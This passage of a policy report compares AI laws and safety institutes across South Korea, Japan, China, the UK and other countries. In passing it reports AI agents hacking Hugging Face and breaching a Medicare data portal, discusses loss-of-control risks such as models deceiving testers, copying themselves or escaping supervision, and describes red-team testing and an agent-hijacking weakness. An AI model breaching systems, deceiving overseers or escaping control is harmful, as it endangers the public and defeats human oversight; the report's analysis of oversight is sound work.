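| Safety (Article 32) | The largest and most advanced models | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; monitor and respond to incidents; send the results to the science ministry |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Systems in listed fields, such as health care, hiring, drinking water and nuclear facilities | Manage risks, plan for users' protection, keep a human in charge and document these measures |

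The third track resembles the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but its duty to assess effects on fundamental rights is softer, since companies need only "make efforts" to do so, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). One product can fall under several tracks. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both high-impact and "high-performance", the government's term for models in the safety track, would have to meet two sets of requirements.

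Article 32 is written for frontier models. The enforcement decree, a detailed rule that the government issued under the act, sets three conditions for the article to apply. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a filing by a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, lists them. The AI must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

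Only the first condition is easy to check. Under the second, a developer could argue that last year's model is no longer among the most advanced. The third is circular, because a company would have to know how dangerous its model was before it knew whether the law required it to assess the danger.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korean officials described these duties as a world first. The EU AI Act's model duties and California's SB 53 both applied earlier, so the claim is true only in the sense that neither the EU nor California is a country.

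In August 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT was consulting on a draft notice that would set procedures for applying Article 32. A developer would have to tell the ministry about a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. It would have to describe its initial response within seven days of that report and, within 15 days, explain the cause, the scale of the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat.

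BSA objects that these deadlines are too short. The first is less demanding than it looks, since the developer only has to report that something happened. BSA has a stronger objection to the definition of an incident, which includes any case where a malfunction "or a similar cause" infringes someone's fundamental rights. South Korea's constitution protects property and personal honour, among other rights, so a chatbot's false accusation of fraud might count as a reportable incident. The ministry could receive so many reports of this kind that it overlooks a serious one. The draft might also fail to cover misuse, because a model that helps a criminal exactly as asked has not obviously malfunctioned.

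The draft also applies to companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24 operations of further training, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and puts the model over it. If the ministry considered the modification "substantial", which the draft doesn't define, and the model met the other two conditions, the second company would take on every duty in Article 32. It would have to assess risks from the original training without having seen the training data or test results, while the original developer would have no duties under the article. BSA wants to limit the second company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That seems fair to the second company, but nobody would then have to assess the rest of the model. The ministry could solve this by requiring the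 original developer to share what it knows.

### Small fines, postponed for at least a year

The maximum administrative fine under the act is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a representative in South Korea when the act requires one, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

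Neglecting Article 32 is not on that list. If a developer never assessed its model's risks, the ministry would have to investigate, establish a violation and issue an order. The developer would owe the fine only if it then ignored the order. The order is a more serious threat than the fine because it could interrupt a product's sales, but the fine for defying it is less than a large developer earns in a minute. The ministry's influence over such a company probably comes mainly from the company's concern for its reputation and its hope of winning Korean government contracts.

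Even these fines are on hold. The US government's market guide *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the grace period as at least one year, so it runs until at least 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The ministry's documents described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", as quoted in IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The EU's model duties also went unenforced for their first year, but within about a month of that year ending, the AI Office had sent developers more than 30 requests for information, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

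In late 2025, civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would make Korean AI less competitive, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation, objected that the compute threshold was too blunt and that the reporting duties focused more on a company's paperwork than on its results.

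Early evidence suggests that the act has affected ordinary companies more than frontier developers. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Cho, 2026) reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. Companies asked which AI-generated content they must label and whether their systems counted as high-impact, although guidelines already existed on both points. The ministry began revising the high-impact AI guidelines and aims to publish the new version in January 2027, or by mid-year at the latest, according to *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

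### Amendments that mostly promote AI

South Korea's Assembly amended the act at the end of December 2025, before it had taken effect, and the changes came into force in two stages, on 22 January and 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes rules on government purchases of AI products and on support for people who have difficulty using AI. The accompanying draft decree widened this group to include job-seekers, farmers and fishers. In October, Lee's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported a further amendment, which requires bodies that build training data with government money to share it through a public hub.

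The act's table of contents shows the same priorities. The official English version from KLRI (2026), the national legislation research institute, includes three articles that legislators had inserted by January 2026. All three are in the chapter on developing the industry, not the one that contains the safety duties.

Some legislators want to change that. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from the conservative legislator Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Kim Sung-won's bill would resemble the NSA's designation of covered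 models in the United States, but would have a basis in statute.

The second responds to a gap that lawyers have also noticed. Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee argued in November that the act does not make clear who bears which duty and lacks adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). Any remedy will probably come through the existing act, because the presidential committee on AI strategy decided on 6 November that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other current laws before writing new ones (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). Defence and national security, which the act excludes, will instead get separate legislation.

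### Japan: a duty to cooperate, with no penalty

In early 2024, Japan's government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The AI Promotion Act that parliament approved on 28 May 2025 takes a very different approach, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls an "innovation-first" blueprint. The Act has applied in full since 1 September 2025.

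Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (official translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has 28 articles, most of them addressed to public bodies. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a national plan for AI, and the government must write guidelines in line with international norms. The act defines no class of frontier models and requires no testing, safety framework or incident report. It names crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the dangers of AI.

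Under Article 7, companies are to "endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the government expects the act to apply to foreign companies too.

If a company refuses to cooperate, the act gives the government no power to compel an answer, order a change, suspend a service or impose a fine. Under Article 16, the government can analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and then give the company guidance or advice. Under Article 25, the headquarters can ask a company for help, such as documents or an explanation. Japan's general law on administrative procedure also forbids officials to treat a company worse because it declined their guidance.

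Article 16 leaves the government some discretion. It may "provide information", which might include warning the public about a company by name, and take "other necessary measures". A court would be unlikely to read the second phrase as a power to punish, because it is so vague. To punish a company, officials would have to rely on another statute, such as the criminal code or the data protection law, or ask parliament for new powers. The act provides for possible changes by requiring the government to review how the law is working and respond to international trends.

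In practice, Japanese officials make requests of AI companies. When OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips of well-known Japanese animated characters in October 2025, the government publicly asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. Such a request is likely to have more influence on a company that wants to do business in Japan's large market than on a small developer that publishes a model from abroad and has no Japanese customers.

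Japan added a voluntary code of principles for generative AI on 25 August 2026. Developers should follow it or explain why they do not, and those that follow it publish information about their models' design, training and data every year, according to Simmons & Simmons. The code deals mainly with intellectual property and lets companies withhold information on safety and security, so it is of little use to anyone worried about severe risks.

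Defenders of Japan's approach can argue that the country gets much of the benefit of EU testing without paying for a regulator. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and any that sell the same model in Japan and the EU already have to evaluate it for the EU. This argument depends on other governments continuing to enforce their rules, and it does not apply to a developer that avoids Europe and California. Japanese officials also lack the AI Office's legal right to see the results.

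### China: the path of a public chatbot

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must follow a set of administrative rules rather than a single AI act. The most important is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public.

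Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* notes that the measures do not explicitly identify high-risk services, so whether a provider must file depends on this phrase. A chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics clearly qualifies.

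The assessment follows a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translations of these rules use the two terms interchangeably. The company first samples each source of training data and rejects any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and at least 2,000 test questions. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

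In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The company sends its assessment report, with its keywords and test questions, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there review the file, usually try the model themselves, and pass the case to the national office. If the regulator accepts the filing, the service gets a number that it must display. "Filing" is a misleading translation, because the service cannot lawfully open to the public until officials have accepted the file, which is very close to licensing. In New York, a developer may carry on once it has filed a statement. Chinese companies that build a product on a model already on file go through a simpler registration.

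The content rules still apply after launch. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, damage national unity, or promote terrorism, violence or obscenity. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it to the authorities and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. Since September 2025, labelling rules have required a visible mark on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it.

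The regulator can order corrections, suspend a service and have foreign services blocked. The measures refer to other statutes for fines, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised its highest fines to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. They also added the law's first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. Like most of Japan's act, this article directs the government and gives developers no new duty.

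China enforces its rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI abuses, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. Published examples included fake images, impersonation and services that had never filed. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, covering emotional dependence and users at risk of suicide.

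### How far content rules reach severe risks

Chinese officials know about the dangers that worry legislators in Brussels and Sacramento. The 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* tell providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They mention systems that might deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, treats loss of control and the spread of weapons knowledge as risks that developers should prevent.

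The binding tests barely cover these subjects. The assessment checks for 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, the theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers. No item requires a company to find out whether its model can copy itself to another computer, deceive its testers or carry out a cyberattack. A company can pass every test without knowing whether its model has the abilities that the document's introduction warns about.

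Content rules give some protection against weapons. The forbidden questions can include requests for bomb-making instructions, and a filter that blocks political topics can also block a recipe for a nerve agent. But the tests measure how a chatbot answers fairly direct questions. A biological risk evaluation of the kind the EU's code requires measures how much a model could help a determined person who splits a project into innocent-looking steps. A model might refuse 95% of the forbidden questions and still help that person a great deal.

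The 2023 measures are even less able to address loss of control. Content rules cover text or images that a user might see, but a model may escape its developer's supervision through actions that produce no such output. This may also happen before release or inside the company, where the measures do not apply. SB 53 at least requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

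Filing gives China's regulator control over a company's own chatbot in China, but little over copies of the model that other people run abroad. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the keyword filters and other surrounding software that much of the companies' compliance depends on.

The argument for taking China's system seriously as safety law is that it could be extended to severe risks. AI services offered to the public must already pass the regulator's review before release, and the regulator has staff who test models and the power to suspend a service. It could add questions on biology or self-replication by revising a technical standard, without new legislation. American officials would need a new statute from Congress to require a comparable review. China could therefore probably impose tests for severe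 risks faster than the United States could. It would still have to extend the rules to models used only inside companies, which would mean supervising research that the government is eager to speed up.

### Vietnam, Taiwan and Kazakhstan

Three more Asian legislatures passed AI laws in late 2025, none of which centres on frontier models. Kazakhstan's president signed its law in November, and it took effect in January 2026. It sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, such as manipulating people's behaviour. Vietnam followed in December with a law that has applied since 1 March 2026. Like the EU's rules for AI systems, it imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, but companies classify their own products and must notify the government of any above the lowest risk level. Taiwan's act, also passed in December, is closer to Japan's. It sets out principles, requires ministries to develop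 a way of classifying risks and contains no penalties for companies. Developers of frontier models will therefore have more rules to follow in Vietnam or Kazakhstan than in Taiwan, though mostly because of how their customers use the models.

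## The United Kingdom and other governments without a frontier AI statute

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and founded one of the first public institutes for testing frontier models, but it has no law specifically regulating the companies that build them. It relies on existing regulators, official guidance and tests that developers agree to. Canada, Australia and India developed similar arrangements in different ways, while Brazil's Senate has passed a broad AI bill.

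### How oversight works without a statute

Under this approach, each regulator applies the laws it already enforces to AI used in its field. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises a bank whose chatbot advises customers, and the medicines regulator decides whether a company may sell scan-reading software as a medical device. As guidance, a government white paper of March 2023 gave regulators five principles to apply (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions) but did not put them into law. Frontier developers let the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, examine their models, though no law requires them to.

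Lord Wood, answering for the government in September 2026, called the UK's policy a "context-based regulatory approach", in which existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The approach works poorly for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model. Suppose a developer trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. British law punishes anyone who makes a biological weapon, and a regulator could act against a laboratory that used the model carelessly. But no regulator could demand the developer's test results or delay the release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says of AI in general that British regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release if they think the risks unacceptable.

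### The promised bill

Lord Wood's answer covered "most" AI systems, which leaves room for an exception. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto had promised one, "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government weakened this to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

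The government never introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. That July an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

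Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

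More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### Two committees, two different laws

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September 2026 called for an AI bill much broader than the one Labour had promised. The bill would sort AI systems by risk, prohibit some uses, require prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and create a single AI regulator with power to punish companies. The committee's main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge AI-assisted decisions. Its bill would therefore resemble the EU's rules for AI systems more than SB 53, although it would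 also place duties on model developers.

The government's response of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Campaigners had already complained that the government's approach "systematically overlooks" the human rights implications of AI (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026).

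Another parliamentary committee made the case for a law on frontier models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Other governments have addressed most of them, though often only in part.

| Gap in Britain | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | California defines catastrophic risk, but developers choose their own thresholds |
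| No statutory power to obtain access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | California requires large developers to address the risks of internal use |
| No evidence of safety before release | Companies that follow the EU's code normally send a report on each model before release |
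| No mandatory incident reporting | The EU and California require it |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw one |
| Too few safeguards when a release cannot be reversed | The EU places the same safety duties on open and closed frontier models |
| Weak liability and redress | The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for models' unintended actions |
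| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects some safety staff |

The committee's members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties. They want targeted rules for known risks and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, along with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. They also argue that British businesses will be slow to adopt AI they do not trust, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

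A duty to prevent harm would go further than the American state laws but would be difficult to enforce. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, and that model weights are hard to control once published.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his alternative on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four proposed guardrails:

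- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. That would go further than the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

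Business Quarter reported that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. He gave no timetable. If Britain waits for the November 2027 summit, more than three years will have passed since the King's Speech before the government introduces a bill.

Burnham gave timing as one reason, telling the committee he had been advised that the decisive choices about AI would fall while Britain was bringing the G20 together. He also said that people in the leading AI companies had told the government that intervention was needed, and that agreed principles would give everyone "the same language" (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Shared principles could also prevent Britain from writing rules that conflict with American or European ones.

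Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but doubted that developers would follow them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Companies may have good reasons to redact such material, but without a law the British government cannot make them show it what they removed.

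As a G20 declaration, the compact would also not bind member governments or companies, so each government would still have to pass a law or persuade developers to cooperate. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, an agreement there would be more valuable than one among Britain's usual allies, but either country could weaken it. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start applying safeguards before the summit because the technology is advancing so quickly.

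For now, the closest thing to AI legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT into the rules for essential services, require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise fines. The bill provides ways to add further requirements, but Burnham conceded that it does not fully deal with AI. As the government describes it, the bill regulates organisations that might be attacked. If an AI agent broke into a water company's systems, the company would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer apparently would not.

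### Canada, Australia and India

Canada came closest to passing a law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and set fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, for the worst offences. The original text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of parliament were asked to approve duties without knowing who would have to follow them. The government later proposed amendments that defined the categories and added duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill.

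Softer measures have taken the old bill's place. Companies can sign a voluntary code on advanced generative AI from September 2023, and Canada has had an AI safety institute since November 2024. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the country had focused too much on warnings and regulation and should pay more attention to the economic benefits. He left open the possibility of reusing parts of the bill.

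In September 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and suggested applying them to highly capable general-purpose models as well. It dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025, and chose instead to rely on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had urged it to pause the guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps.

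Less than a year later the government announced new measures after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach happened in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. Supporters of the guardrails can fairly say that Australia had given up a chance to impose duties on developers. But the guardrails may not have helped the government learn of the breach any sooner, since the ten dealt mainly with how companies manage and document risks, and none specifically required companies to report incidents to the government.

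India's government chose guidelines from the start, publishing the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights can deal with many of the risks. They also recommend a database of AI incidents, a governance group to coordinate ministries and a larger role for India's AI safety institute.

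India makes binding rules when it can use an existing statute. In February 2026 it amended the rules under its Information Technology Act to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The act was well suited to this because it already governs online platforms. A duty to test whether a model can help make weapons would be harder to base on such a law, because the danger may exist before any platform carries the model's output.

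### Brazil's broad bill

Brazil fits this group least well, because its legislators have been working on a binding law. The Senate passed Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025 but had not voted on it by the end of the year.

The Brazilian Senate's text bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on high-risk systems, much as the EU does. It also has rules for general-purpose and generative systems that pose systemic risk, so it would reach at least some frontier developers. The maximum fine is 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation or, for a company, 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. The country's data protection authority would coordinate enforcement among existing regulators.

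If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate must consider the changes before the bill can go to the president. But the bill is less likely to lapse than Canada's was, because the Chamber's rules allow a bill that began in the Senate to survive the end of a legislature. The arrival of new deputies in February 2027 would not by itself kill it.

### Flexibility and refusal

Governments that wait can learn from the mistakes of those that legislated earlier. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, and the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. A British law written in 2024 might well have had similar faults. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, also notes that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

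Britain can also act quickly when it has to. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day to keep a steelworks open. The AI Security Institute already employs people who can test models, so the government could bring in a new law without first recruiting them. Waiting to legislate is therefore less risky for Britain than for a country with little expertise of its own.

But waiting helps only if the government learns of a danger in time to act, which the leaders of the AI Security Institute doubt. In a letter to Burnham, they warned that clear evidence of AI sharply accelerating its own development "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Parliament could pass an emergency law in a day, but it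 could not recover model weights that people had already downloaded.

The British government would get such evidence mainly through voluntary cooperation, which has a mixed record. Most of the developers that promised access at Bletchley were slow to give it, and a Commons committee then urged the government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. However, the business committee now calls the institute's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation for it.

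A weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to refuse a test or delay it until after release. Publicly naming a company that does so might embarrass a famous one but would have little effect on a developer with no British customers. A company that allows the test can also ignore the findings. The business committee stresses that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

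A statute would not solve every problem of access either, such as the White House's reported request that developers hold models back from British testers. Britain could make access a condition of sale, but it could not make an American company defy an American export control. A company facing conflicting rules might keep its model out of Britain, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack people there. This is the best argument for Burnham's compact, since only an agreement that included the United States could resolve the conflict.

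Britain need not wait for the compact before legislating. Parliament could pass a short act requiring developers that do business in Britain to report serious incidents and give the institute access to their models. Parliament could set detailed safety standards later. The two duties would put Burnham's second and third guardrails into practice, so they would be unlikely to conflict with anything he hopes to agree. They would also give the government the information it needs to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. Keeping flexibility is therefore a much stronger reason to delay detailed standards than to delay these duties.

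The main drawback might be harm to the institute's relationship with developers. Companies may tell a research partner things they would not tell a regulator, and their lawyers might limit what staff could share once the law set a minimum. Parliament could reduce this risk by leaving the institute to test models and giving another body the power to punish companies that refuse.

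## National AI safety institutes: mandates, money and access to models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A government needs to be able to identify dangerous models before it can make much use of a power to block them. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one, often under another name.

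A regulator can give companies orders and punish those that disobey, which most institutes cannot do. A standards body writes technical specifications for others to apply, while an institute mainly runs tests itself. Private evaluators such as METR run similar tests, but without a government's classified knowledge. These categories overlap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the EU's AI Office evaluates models and enforces the law governing them.

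### How an institute tests a model

Safety institutes usually sign an agreement with a developer before testing its models. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The annual report of the British science department, which runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions similar agreements with the major frontier developers (DSIT, 2026).

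Testers and developers have to agree on which version of the model to test. Companies put filters around their public models to block dangerous requests. Testing the filtered version shows how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. Developers therefore let AISI switch off some filters, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains.

The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers, which a computer can grade. They measure what a model knows but show little about what it can do when it works alone for hours. To test that, AISI builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Testers give the model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it choose its own steps. They repeat the exercise many times, because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Other specialists try to write prompts that get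 past the model's safeguards.

AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes, including the American one, use it. Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test.

The testers then tell the developer what they found, ideally while there is still time to fix it. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

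Institutes publish their findings last, and often only in part. An institute that revealed a developer's trade secrets might not get access to the next model, and one that published a working attack would help criminals. AISI does not certify models as safe, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but may miss one if they ask in the wrong way.

### Money, staff and legal basis

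| Institute | Founded | Legal basis | Money and staff | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | No statute; part of the science department | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review and £120 million more announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | No |
| US CAISI | November 2023 | No statute; part of NIST | About $11 million a year | No |
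| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision and the AI Act | Commission budget; more than 125 staff for all its tasks | Yes |
| Japan | February 2024 | No statute; hosted by a government IT agency | Paid for through its host | No |
| Singapore | May 2024 | No statute; hosted by a university | S$50 million for the host centre | No |
| Canada | November 2024 | No statute; part of the industry department | C$50 million over five years | No |
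| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Basic Act | Paid for through a state research institute | No, though the science ministry can investigate |
| India | January 2025 | No statute; a network of universities and other bodies | Part of the national AI programme | No |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | No statute; part of the industry department | A$29.9 million | No |

Britain spends far more than the others. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports funding of £240 million. Even spread over four years, that is about $80 million a year, roughly seven times CAISI's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory on biological threats. By spring 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that it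 attracts leading engineers although it pays less than private companies.

Only the British and American institutes have a long public record of testing the leading developers' models before release. The smaller institutes mostly study models already available, and several concentrate on local problems, such as how well a chatbot's safeguards work in their countries' languages.

The AI Office's staff figure is hard to compare with AISI's, because many of its employees draft guidance, supervise companies or promote AI in Europe. The office also uses outside experts, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on evaluating severe risks. The AI Office is the only body in the table that can force a developer to hand over a model.

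China has a network instead of a single institute. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, state research bodies and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some members test models, but the association has no authority over companies. A separate body, the Cyberspace Administration, decides whether a company may release a chatbot to the public.

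### Two new names in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry.

The institute's research programme changed less than many observers expected when they took its new name to mean that it had given up on wider dangers. Three months after the renaming, the industry association techUK (2025) found that the institute was still working on keeping AI under human control, on disruption to society and on AI's power to manipulate opinion. The main work it dropped was the study of unfair treatment, which British regulators already cover.

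In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI kept the voluntary tests for weapons and hacking abilities. It also took on assessing foreign models, including for backdoors, and opposing foreign rules that the administration considers a burden on American companies.

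These added tasks give CAISI a conflict of interest that AISI has to a lesser degree. CAISI is supposed to help American AI win abroad, so it has a reason to publicise the faults of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones. Its measurements may still be accurate, but outsiders need to see its methods before they can trust the comparisons.

### What CAISI gained and lost in 2026

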